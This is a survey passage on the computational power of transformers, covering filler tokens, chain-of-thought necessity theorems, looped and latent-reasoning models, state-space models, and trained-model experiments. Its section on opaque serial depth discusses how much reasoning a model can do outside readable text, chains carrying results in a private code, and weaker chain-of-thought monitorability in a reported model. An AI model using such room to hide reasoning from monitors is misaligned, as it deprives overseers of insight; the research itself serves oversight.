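*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers with filler tokens can solve every problem in TC0, using the same weights for all input lengths. The proof writes each problem as a logical formula whose variables stand for positions in the input. For an input of length $n$, a formula with $m$ variables needs $n^m$ filler tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. With ten inputs, numbered from 0, and three variables, token 472 tests the case $i=4$, $j=7$, $k=2$. To evaluate "there is a $k$ such that ...", each token averages the results of the ten tokens that share its $i$ and $j$. The average is at least 0.1 if any of the ten results is true, and 0 otherwise. Each logical operation takes one layer,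 so the depth depends on the formula and not on the input length.

Li and colleagues showed that a model can reach the same two classes without filler if its width grows polynomially. Filler tokens can therefore also reduce the model size needed, but only its width. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that once a model has polynomially many filler tokens, extra width adds nothing to the class of problems it can solve, provided that each position has room for about log $n$ bits. The class depends on depth and on whether precision grows, and it is the same for softmax and averaging attention. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) likewise describes padding as supplying workspace and repeated layers as supplying serial depth.

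No one has proved whether filler tokens add anything at log precision. At constant precision, circuits of some fixed polynomial size can simulate models without filler, and AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits. London and Kanade use this to show that models can solve strictly more problems with filler than without it, if their weights can differ for each input length. The same argument at log precision would need a problem in TC0 proven to require more than about $n^2$ wires, but the known lower bounds are barely above $n$.

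Amiri and colleagues proved, without relying on any conjecture, that if attention picks a single position, a chain of dots for parity must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of bits. That makes it much longer than the chain of running parities. Dots didn't help their trained softmax models with parity either. London and Kanade trained two-layer models to compute parity with dots on strings of up to 300 bits, while models without dots did no better than chance by about 100 bits. But training had to supply a target for each dot: whether the string contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on. Without these targets, no model did better than chance at any length.

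### Large models have started to benefit from dots

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested dots as filler and found no benefit, and Pfau and colleagues cite similar results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. Newer models can benefit, however. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that counting up from 1 before answering, with no written reasoning, raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%.

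In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found larger gains on short systems of equations, such as "$ab = 51$; $da = 2ab - 21$; what is $3da - 79$?" Filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%, though neither model had special training with filler. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, since computation at a position can't use later text.

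Brauer and colleagues also decoded what DeepSeek V3 held at each position and layer. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another at the answer position, with later results in higher layers. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. With a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots therefore seem to spread an ordinary forward pass across more positions, as the theory allows. These problems have a small, fixed number of steps, so a deep model can fit them into one pass. When the researchers replaced the stored values at the dots with those from another question, that question's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible tokens, but it became the model's answer only 6.4% of the time.

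Filler tokens can help even when the model doesn't use them to work on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, which depended heavily on the task and the type of filler. When Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers, the types of filler that helped most without worked examples reduced accuracy when the prompt included ten. The gain without examples remained when the researchers blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, so the filler must have helped in some way other than working on the question, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention.

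### The ceiling of a task

The results so far compare what the best possible models can do. He and colleagues start instead from a model that somebody has already trained, and ask how much of its accuracy can survive if its chain loses its content. They answer this with the *ceiling* of a task, the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can achieve on it. At log precision, the shallow circuits are those of TC0. For depth $d$ and size $n^s$, the ceiling is

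$$\text{ceiling}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\; \Pr_{x,r}\,[\,C(x,r) = y(x)\,],$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits within those limits, $x$ is a random input of length $n$, $r$ is a string of random bits that the circuit may use, and $y(x)$ is the right answer. The limits $d$ and $s$ have to come before $n$, because at any single length a large enough circuit is a lookup table with every answer.

The paper distinguishes three degrees of seriality:

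- A task is *inherently serial*, as before, if every family of shallow circuits fails on some input.
- It is *average-case serial* if there is a fixed fraction of inputs, say 10%, such that every shallow circuit fails on at least that fraction once inputs are long enough.
- It is *maximally serial* if shallow circuits do no better than guessing, apart from an advantage that shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every $k$.

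Products in different groups cover the whole range, if TC0 ≠ NC1:

| Task | Ceiling for long lists | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | 1 | Not serial |
| Even four-card shuffles paired with a five-position dial | 1 | Not serial |
| Even five-card shuffles, where almost every list has at most three shuffles that move anything | Close to 1 | Inherently serial |
| All five-card shuffles, in random lists | 1/60, twice the chance level | Average-case serial |
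| Even five-card shuffles, in random lists | 1/60, the chance level | Maximally serial |

When the shuffles in a sequence can be any of the 120 for five cards, a circuit can count the odd ones. That count shows whether the product is odd or even, which leaves 60 candidates to guess from. If all the shuffles are even, the product is always even, so this shortcut doesn't narrow the candidates.

### Three theorems from one lemma

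The theorems rest on a lemma about procedures that run a model a constant number of times. As with short chains, a constant number of passes adds only constant depth, so a shallow circuit can simulate the whole procedure. The circuit can also simulate the random choice of each token, because this only requires comparing a random number with running totals of the probabilities. So the procedure's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling for shallow circuits.

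The *Necessity* theorem concerns a model that writes its chain as usual and then has it replaced by dots, random tokens or a repeat of the question. The replacement doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so the passes that produced the chain don't affect the answer. The answer depends only on a shallow step that produces the replacement and one pass that reads it. By the lemma, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

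The *Depth* theorem asks whether some shallow procedure could have written the chain. Let $\eta$ be the average distance between the imitator's chains and the model's own, meaning the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any set of chains. If the model reads an imitated chain instead of its own, its accuracy changes by at most $\eta$. But the imitator never sees the model's chain, so the Necessity theorem limits the resulting accuracy to the ceiling. Hence

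$$\text{accuracy with the model's own chain} - \text{ceiling} \le \eta.$$

Shallow procedures get at most about 1.7% of long random lists of even five-card shuffles right. If a model gets 90% right, every shallow imitator is at a distance of at least 0.88 from it. A shallow procedure can also produce a chain of constant length, so adding such a chain can't raise its accuracy above that limit.

This theorem shows that the number of dependent steps must grow with the length of the list, but not how fast. He and colleagues conjecture that multiplying shuffles takes a chain of at least about $n/\log n$ tokens. The conjecture is false if the width may grow polynomially, because two layers then need only about $n/(\log n)^2$ tokens, as noted earlier. It may hold if the width is fixed.

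The *Locality* theorem covers the step from the finished chain to the answer. The model takes that step in one pass, so a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the chain at least as accurately as the model does, which means all the serial work must already be in the chain.

None of the three theorems requires the chain to be readable by people or to describe the model's reasoning truthfully. The tokens must carry intermediate results, but they could do so in a private code. The same lemma also applies to a constant number of steps in hidden states.

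### Why random lists are as hard as the worst ones

The 1/60 ceiling comes from a theorem that Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola published in 2013. They proved that if TC0 ≠ NC1, shallow circuits can hardly distinguish random lists of even permutations of five cards from random lists with a particular product. A shallow circuit that predicted the product noticeably better than chance could distinguish them, so under the same assumption no such circuit exists.

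He and colleagues also give a direct proof, which starts by disguising a list. Take any three shuffles $g_1, g_2, g_3$, choose random shuffles $h_0, \dots, h_3$, and multiply:

$$(h_0^{-1}g_1h_1)(h_1^{-1}g_2h_2)(h_2^{-1}g_3h_3) = h_0^{-1}(g_1g_2g_3)h_3.$$

The inner $h$s cancel, so anyone who knows $h_0$ and $h_3$ can recover the original product from the disguised one. The disguised list is still completely random, whatever the original was.

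Suppose a shallow circuit did slightly better than chance on random lists. A larger circuit could disguise one hard list in many ways, run the first circuit on all the copies in parallel and undo the disguises. Picking the most common answer might fail, because the first circuit could give a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. The larger circuit would instead compare the distribution of answers with a stored record of how often the first circuit makes each error. For even five-card shuffles, only the true product matches that record. Polynomially many copies are enough, so the larger circuit would still be shallow and would get every list right, which contradicts the conjecture.

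The proof uses a slightly stronger form of the conjecture, in which shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length. Under the usual form, both the failure and the ceiling hold at infinitely many lengths. At constant precision, parity can replace the shuffles, and the proof needs no conjecture.

This result removes the objection that the theorems rule out only perfect accuracy, at least for this task. A fixed-depth, polynomial-width model that answers immediately can't get most long lists right while failing on only a few hard ones. The result doesn't establish how long the lists must be for this to hold.

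### Small models on products of shuffles

He and colleagues trained models of width 512 with two, four or eight layers. On even shuffles of five cards, the four-layer models that wrote running products were 100% accurate at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models whose training ended with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer scored 71% to 80% on lists of 32 with the chain, and also fell to chance without it.

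Other models answered in a single pass, after training that gave them the correct running product at every position. They could follow about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. This fits the idea that depth limits how many steps one pass can perform.

The ceiling doesn't explain some of the failures. The researchers trained four-layer models to write only every second, fourth or eighth product, and so on. All stayed at chance, even though four-layer models had learned to combine about 30 shuffles in one pass when training supplied every product. On the solvable group of four-card shuffles with a dial, the ceiling is 1, but single-pass models reached only 25% at length 128. They had learned the part of the product that doesn't depend on order and guessed the rest. Models trained with filler in place of the chain stayed at chance on every group, even for adding eight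 numbers modulo 60. The researchers acknowledge that they can't test the theorems with models that have learned nothing.

### Erasing and shuffling the chains of reasoning models

The same paper applies these tests to four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters: three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. Each model wrote its reasoning, the researchers edited it, and the model then had to answer immediately. All four models answered questions from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen3-32B also answered questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder competition for American school students.

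Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 points on AIME 2025. Random tokens, a repeated question and an empty chain had similar effects.

| What the researchers did to the finished chain | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replaced it with filler | Accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82 |
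| Shuffled its sentences | Accuracy changed by at most 0.045 |
| Shuffled its tokens | Accuracy fell to about the level of an empty chain |
| Kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% (Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024) | Accuracy was 13%, 33% or 60% |

The sentence shuffle affected only the pass that reads the answer, because the model had already written the steps in order. It therefore doesn't show that order is unimportant when the model writes the steps. To read the answer, the model needs to find the sentence that states the result, wherever it is. The shortened chains fit this explanation, since the correct answer appeared in 16%, 38% and 68% of them, slightly more often than the model gave it.

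After the token shuffle, 33% to 45% of the chains still contained the answer as an intact string, but the models couldn't use it. He and colleagues suggest that recovering it would require reordering the tokens, which is serial work. Their own theory allows a simpler explanation, that the drop after shuffling may be due entirely to how the models read unusual text. They construct two models that write identical chains, but one reads a shuffled chain perfectly while the other does no better than chance.

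### Does erasing a chain show that the model needed it?

The drop in accuracy after the chain is erased shows that a particular model relied on its chain, but not that the task requires one. The Necessity theorem sets an upper bound on accuracy after erasing, and if that bound is 1, the theorem allows any drop, including none. Nobody knows the bound for MATH-500 or AIME.

A comparison in the same paper makes the problem concrete. The researchers gave Qwen3 models products from three groups, described as rotations of an object. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-32B on lists of four:

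| Group | Ceiling for long lists | With the chain | With filler instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even five-card shuffles | 1/60 | 62% | 1% |
| Addition modulo 60 | 1 | 60% | 1% |
| Four-card shuffles with a dial | 1 | 65% | 3% |

The model lost almost all its accuracy in all three cases. He and colleagues had expected almost no drop for the two solvable groups, and they report that they were wrong. The models worked through all three products step by step and didn't use the shortcut that the solvable groups allow. The ceiling can't explain the drop for the five-card shuffles either, because a shallow circuit could easily give the right answer for a list of only four.

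Erasing the chain also leaves a model with thousands of meaningless tokens where its reasoning would normally be, which its training didn't prepare it for. A fairer test of whether the chain is necessary would compare the model with one trained to answer directly. The small models allow that comparison for parity, which a single pass can compute at log precision. Models that had learned to write running parities fell from 100% accuracy to about 50% when the researchers erased the chain. Models of the same size trained without a chain, but with the running parity as a target at every position, reached at least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs.

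An erased model is itself a shallow procedure, so its accuracy is a lower bound on the best accuracy a shallow procedure can reach. At least a third of MATH-500 therefore needs no written steps, and the true share could be much higher.

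## Can repeated layers or hidden-state reasoning save size in the same way?

A looped transformer also gains serial depth, by running one block of layers several times before it produces a token. Running four layers six times gives the depth of 24 layers with a sixth of the layer parameters. For five-card shuffles, looping saves as many parameters as a chain of thought does.

### One layer, run ten times

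The ten-level merging model described earlier needs ten copies of its 14,400-entry table. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* proves that a single layer, repeated $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ times, can multiply $n$ elements of any finite group at constant precision. For 1,024 shuffles of five cards, the construction needs a width of 54 and 14,442 units in the small network. Like a model that writes running products, it stores the table once, but it runs ten loops instead of writing 1,024 tokens.

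The number of loops has to grow with the length of the list. A model that always runs its block ten times is an ordinary fixed-depth model with repeated weights, so it stays within TC0.

Loops can also imitate a chain of thought token by token. Suppose a model would write $m$ tokens. The looped version receives the question followed by $m$ blank tokens. The first loop fills the first blank with the first token the model would have written, and each later loop fills the next one. A counter at each position determines when that position may change, and the small network converts hidden values into the encoding of a definite token. So $m$ loops of a slightly larger model can do whatever the original model can do by writing $m$ tokens, as long as the chain always uses the most likely token.

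Using loops to imitate a written chain keeps the model small but wastes computation. Each loop updates every position, so 1,024 loops over 2,048 positions take about two million position updates per layer, compared with about 2,000 for a model that writes its chain and stores earlier results.

Loops have an advantage when the work can run in parallel. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) notes that about log $n$ loops can decide whether one-way links lead from one point in a network to another, whereas a chain of log $n$ tokens leaves the model in TC0.

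### What loops add in trained models

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* also compares trained models with and without loops. In the second task below, the model has to follow 32 pointers back through a string of letters. The third consists of chains of assignments with arithmetic modulo 7.

| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Separate layers, same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100% |
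| Following 32 pointers | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% |
| Chains of assignments | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% |

On these tasks, extra depth helped and extra parameters added almost nothing. The addition result shows that training found a good solution when the model had more layers to run. It doesn't show that the task requires depth that grows with the input, because addition is in TC0.

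The same researchers trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The largest had 24 layers and a billion parameters. They tested the models on factual questions without reference material, on math word problems, and on short puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?".

| Model | Factual questions | Word problems | Assignment puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, once | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
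| 12 layers, once | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, twice | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, once | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, six times | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looping recovered most of what the small models had lost on the word problems and puzzles, but less of what they had lost on facts. This makes sense if facts take up parameters, since running a layer twice doesn't give it more room to store them.

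However, depth can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also trained a 24-layer model with separate weights and a penalty that pushed successive blocks of layers to resemble one another. The penalty raised the model's score on word problems from 29.3 to 36.4 without changing its depth or number of parameters. Repeating similar layers seems to help a model learn these tasks in a way the circuit argument doesn't cover.

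### How many parameters is a loop worth?

Recent work has measured the value of a loop by its effect on prediction error for ordinary text. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, fitted 116 training runs with the formula

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi}N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}.$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of parameters in the looped block, $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number outside it, and $r$ is the number of loops. A $\varphi$ of 1 would mean that a loop is as good as a new block with its own weights, and 0 would mean that loops add nothing. The best fit gave $\varphi = 0.46$. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

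Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, used nearly 600 runs and a formula that levels off as loops increase. The table compares how many times over the looped block's parameters count under the two fits:

| Loops | Schwethelm and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues | If loops were as good as new layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8 |

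Schwethelm and colleagues kept the total depth at 20 layers and shrank the block as they added loops, while Xiong and colleagues let depth grow. The second fit never rises above about 3, partly because the researchers chose a formula with a ceiling.

In both studies, when the training budget could be spent freely, the best model had no loops. Loops make more sense when memory is scarce. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, a model with two loops and 344 million parameters slightly outperformed the best unlooped model, which had 471 million, but it used 8% more training computation.

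These figures are of little use for judging tasks like the shuffle problem, because prediction error on web text depends heavily on stored knowledge and so can understate the benefit of extra depth. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which looped models did worse than ordinary models on prediction error and factual knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning benchmarks. They also describe two larger looped models, Huginn and Ouro, with up to about 3 billion parameters, which often match much larger models but need proportionally more training computation.

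A looped model could in principle run more loops on longer questions. In models of 140 and 370 million parameters, *Parcae* (2026) found that the benefit of adding loops after training levels off predictably. The theoretical saving requires a model that keeps making progress as it runs more loops, and training on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that.

### Feeding vectors back in place of tokens

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is closer to an ordinary chain of thought. After each forward pass, the model feeds its final hidden vector into the bottom layer in place of the next token. The next pass can start from that result, so each step adds depth just as a written token does.

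A hidden-state vector can carry far more information than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit values holds 65,536 bits. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) describes how a model can use this capacity to explore several routes through a graph at once.

A simple version of such a search gives each point in the network its own direction in the vector, which at first contains only the starting point. In each step, attention finds the links from every point already in the vector and adds the points they lead to. After five steps, the vector contains every point within five links of the start. If the target is 20 links away, the search takes 20 steps, no matter how many wrong turns are possible. A written search has to name the points it visits one after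 another, or follow a single route that may be wrong.

This approach requires a wider model, because a vector that can hold any subset of 1,000 points needs at least 1,000 bits, and this simple version uses one value per point. A written search can keep its record in the text instead, so the model can stay narrow.

*A Formal Comparison* proves a general version of this trade-off. To evaluate a circuit, a written chain needs a number of steps proportional to the number of gates. Coconut or a looped model can evaluate a whole level of gates at once, so its step count is proportional to the circuit's depth. But in the construction for hidden-state reasoning, the number of parameters grows with the number of gates.

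For the earlier circuit with 1,000 levels of 100 gates, the gate-by-gate chain takes 100,000 tokens, using two layers and a width of under 60. The parallel construction takes only about 1,000 loops, but its width is on the order of 100,000. Filler tokens could provide some of that workspace in place of width, as the last section explained, but the parallel method would still use more space to save time.

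These models can solve exactly the problems in TC$^k$ when they have polynomial width, logarithmic precision and about $(\log n)^k$ loops. TC$^k$ is the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits with majority gates whose depth grows with $(\log n)^k$. A written chain of about $(\log n)^k$ tokens can only solve problems in TC$^{k-1}$, because each stretch of $\log n$ tokens adds only constant depth to the circuit.

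In the paper's experiments, a looped model multiplied 64 shuffles perfectly with six loops, the number of rounds needed to merge them in pairs, but did no better than chance with four. Models trained to write shortened chains succeeded with 32 steps and failed with 16. For edit distance, eight loops reached 90.7% and 64 written steps reached 94.8%, so fewer steps didn't always give better results. These tests used looped models because Coconut proved harder to train.

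Comparing loops with tokens also favors loops, since each loop repeats the computation for the whole text. The paper defends the comparison by arguing that modern hardware handles such parallel work efficiently, so the two methods have similar waiting times.

*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) combines the two forms of hidden-state reasoning. It uses a fixed number of hidden vectors as a workspace, and a looped model refines them all together instead of generating them one by one, as some earlier methods do.

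### Where written steps keep an advantage

Models usually sample each written token from the probabilities they compute, so a chain of thought can run a randomized algorithm. For example, it can estimate how many settings make a certain kind of formula true by trying random settings and counting the successes. Coconut and looped models, as *A Formal Comparison* defines them, make no random choices until they produce an output token.

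The paper proves that written chains can therefore approximate some counts, and sample from some distributions, that hidden-state reasoning can't. The proof assumes that random methods can approximate counts efficiently in cases where no deterministic method can. This assumption is shakier than TC0 ≠ NC1, because most complexity theorists expect that efficient algorithms never need randomness. If this also holds for approximation, the gap disappears. A designer could also give a looped model some random bits.

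### Why Mamba's running state adds no depth

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba update a running state after every token, but the updates are so simple that a circuit can skip the intermediate states and compute the final one directly. A thousand updates between the first shuffle and the last therefore don't provide the serial depth they seem to.

In S4, every token multiplies the state by the same matrix, so a thousand updates amount to raising one matrix to a power. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so multiplying them in a different order gives the same result, but the result of a series of shuffles depends on their order. Stacking a few layers lets these models track some kinds of order, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proves that they can't solve problems outside TC0 with any fixed number of layers.

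Two small changes remove this limit. One lets each token choose a full matrix instead of a diagonal one. A shuffle of five cards can be written as a five-by-five matrix with a single 1 in each row and column, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. One layer can then hold the running product. The computation still runs well in parallel, because multiplying the matrices in pairs takes only about log $n$ rounds.

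The other change is to apply a nonlinear function at every update, for example

$$h_i = \text{sgn}(A h_{i-1} + B x_i),$$

where sgn keeps only the sign of each value. This turns the model into a traditional recurrent network, which can imitate any machine with a fixed number of states in one layer. Nonlinear updates don't merge into a single update of the same form, so the machine generally has to carry them out in order. That gives the model real serial depth but makes training on long texts slow.

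The researchers trained all these models to give the running product at every position and recorded the fewest layers that reached 90% accuracy. On the even shuffles of five cards, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as lists grew. The recurrent network and the version with full matrices needed only one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba also needed more layers for the solvable group of four-card shuffles with a dial, where the circuit bound doesn't require it. Training difficulties or limits below TC0 must therefore account for part of the pattern. The paper leaves open whether full matrices are practical in large language models.

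### The longest computation without a readable step

People can read written steps, but not loops or hidden vectors. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this difference using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do between readable steps.

To define it, they mark some points in the computation as readable, usually the input and output tokens. For each readable point $u$, let $f_u$ be the function that computes it from the readable points before it. Then

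$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u\; \min_{C}\; \text{depth}(C),$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits that compute $f_u$ and have a size polynomial in the number of the model's parameters. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table could replace almost any computation with a much shallower one.

The gates here work on floating-point numbers of fixed precision rather than single bits. A gate can add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a function such as the exponential to one. Adding 1,000 numbers therefore takes a tree of depth ten. Depth grows slightly with the length of the text, unlike in the TC0 analysis, where one majority gate can take any number of inputs.

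Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, so the researchers build one by following the model's own operations, which gives an upper bound. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, shows how this works. In 22 of the layers, attention looks back over at most 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the depth. The other four look at all $T$ tokens, and each adds $151 + 2\log_2 T$. Together with the input and output steps, the total is

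$$4370 + 8\log_2 T.$$

Doubling the length of the text adds only eight. At the longest text each model accepts, the bounds for the family are:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes such bounds from a model's code. For Gemma 3, it gives figures about 28% higher than the hand calculations. It gives a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth for their size. However, their example had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B had 48, which accounts for most of the difference in depth.

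Architecture matters much more. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $D$ the width and $K$ the number of hidden reasoning steps. The last column omits the logarithms and uses $L = 62$, $T = 100{,}000$ and, for the continuous chain, $K = 100{,}000$.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its steps | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 62 |
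| Recurrent network | $(L+T)\log D$ | 100,062 |
| Continuous chain of thought | $LK(\log T + \log D)$ | 6.2 million |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ | – |

The recurrent network's figure contains a sum because information can only move up a layer or forward to the next token. With a continuous chain, information returns to the bottom layer at every step and can pass through all 62 layers again.

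### What counts as readable?

The result depends on which points in the computation count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can use a point's contents to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or whether training pushed those contents towards human text. They admit that both tests involve judgement.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later proposed a more specific rule that developers can apply before training. A step counts as readable if the model learned to produce ordinary text or other human media there, if later training added no new kinds of output, and if nobody modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider blends of several possible tokens readable, but Redwood doesn't. Redwood's rule still counts a written chain as readable if ordinary training has turned it into gibberish,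 because nobody can tell in advance whether that will happen.

Redwood also allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values and limits the circuit to $10^{26}$ gates. With these gates and a more efficient circuit, its depth bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure. The absolute numbers therefore mean little, and Redwood advises companies that keep their architectures secret to report depth as a multiple of a known model's depth.

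By this measure, a looped transformer's depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops, and a thousand Coconut steps multiply depth by a thousand. Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's, because an equivalent parallel computation exists. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeatedly rescaling just 16 numbers adds about 12,200 to the depth, although this step has no learned parameters and is very unlikely to conceal planning. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition.

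Low opaque depth appeals to people who want to monitor AI systems because long serial reasoning then has to pass through text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures for this reason, and Redwood wants companies to disclose how deep their models are. Low depth is only a partial safeguard, because a ten-layer model can already combine 1,024 shuffles without writing anything, and a readable token shows an intermediate result but not necessarily how the model reached it.

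OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has made this a practical concern. According to Redwood, its chain of thought is substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier OpenAI models. Some reports suggest that it loops its layers. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and Redwood thinks it is possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as the models just before it. It remains unclear why its chain of thought is less useful for monitoring.

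## Can training find the solutions that the theory says exist?

Training usually finds a step-by-step solution if the examples include the steps, but it often misses solutions that produce the answer in one pass, even when suitable weights provably exist. When a model fails without a chain of thought, its accuracy doesn't show whether training missed weights that would have worked or no such weights exist for a model of that size.

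### The first controlled tests

Feng and colleagues tested their theory on small transformers in 2023. For each of four tasks, they trained some models to write out the steps and others to give only the answer. The models had a width of 256 and four attention heads, and each training set had a million examples.

| Task | Sizes |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 4, 5 or 6 operators |
| Linear equations | 3, 4 or 5 variables |
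| Longest rising sequence that can be picked out of a list, in order | 50, 80 or 100 numbers |
| Edit distance between two strings | Average length of 12, 16 or 20 |

Three-layer models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect on every task at every input size. Models with three, four or five layers that answered directly mostly had accuracy below 60%. Extra layers usually helped these models, but they still did badly on longer inputs. In a separate test, a three-layer model trained to write out the steps for expressions with up to 15 operators also did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

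These results fit the circuit argument but are a weak test of it. The longest expressions in the main comparison had six operators, and the theorem doesn't rule out a five-layer model evaluating those in one pass. Training also gave the models that wrote out steps more feedback, correcting them on every token of the working and the others only on the answer.

In 2024, Li and colleagues added a control for the extra labels that come with training on intermediate steps. Their models had a width of 512, eight heads and varying numbers of layers. Each model trained for a million training steps on fresh batches of 64 examples, in one of three ways. The first group gave only the answer, and the second wrote the intermediate steps. The third, called "hint", predicted the intermediate results at the input positions, so it got the same extra labels as the second group but could never use a predicted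 result as input.

On addition modulo 7, which lies in TC0, shallow models with hints did well at moderate lengths, but written steps worked better on long inputs. On products of five-card shuffles, only the models that wrote the steps did well. The others mostly stayed near 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. Written steps also beat hints on evaluating circuits and on iterated squaring, and the gap was widest for models with few layers. The models that wrote steps achieved these results even though a chain counted as correct only if every token in it was right.

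Iterated squaring is weak evidence for the circuit-complexity argument. The model sees a prime $p$, a number $r$ and a row of squaring signs, and must square $r$ modulo $p$ once for each sign. Cryptographers conjecture that no parallel method beats squaring step by step, but only for very large moduli with secret factors. The experiment used primes below 1,000, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't meet the conjecture's conditions. With numbers this small, the results soon repeat. Starting from 3 modulo 7, they alternate between 2 and 4, so the answer depends only on whether the number of squarings is odd or even. In general, a circuit can count the signs and look up the answer in a large table of fixed size. This version of the task is therefore in TC0, so the limits of TC0 can't explain why the models that answered without a chain of thought failed.

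### Parity with secret positions

Intermediate steps might make a task easier to learn, even when the model could compute the answer in one pass. The usual test case is a version of parity in which only some of the bits count. The input has $n$ bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in $k$ particular positions are 1. These positions are the same in every example, but the model isn't given them.

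A model with the right positions in its weights only has to count the 1s there, which a TC0 circuit can do. But training has to find those positions, and with 64 bits and 32 secret positions, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible sets. A set with 31 of the 32 positions right and one wrong predicts the answer exactly half the time, so its accuracy gives no sign that it is nearly correct. Gradient descent relies on small changes that each reduce the error a little, but almost no small change reduces the error here.

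Now suppose the examples include running parities. If the bits are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4, the chain is 0, 1 and the answer is 0. Each token depends only on the previous one and a single new bit. With 64 bits, each step has 64 candidates for that bit, and the right one fits every example. Finding all 32 secret positions therefore involves 32 × 64 = 2,048 candidates.

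The examples without steps also contain enough information to find the positions. An ordinary program can do this by treating each example as an equation, and it needs roughly as many examples as there are bits. So the obstacle is the training method, not the number of layers the final computation needs.

### One update is enough when the steps are given

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves both sides of this contrast. Its chain merges the secret bits in pairs, then merges the results in pairs until one bit remains, so 32 secret bits take 31 written tokens. The model is a one-layer transformer with a small built-in network that combines two bits, so it only has to learn which two positions to read at each step.

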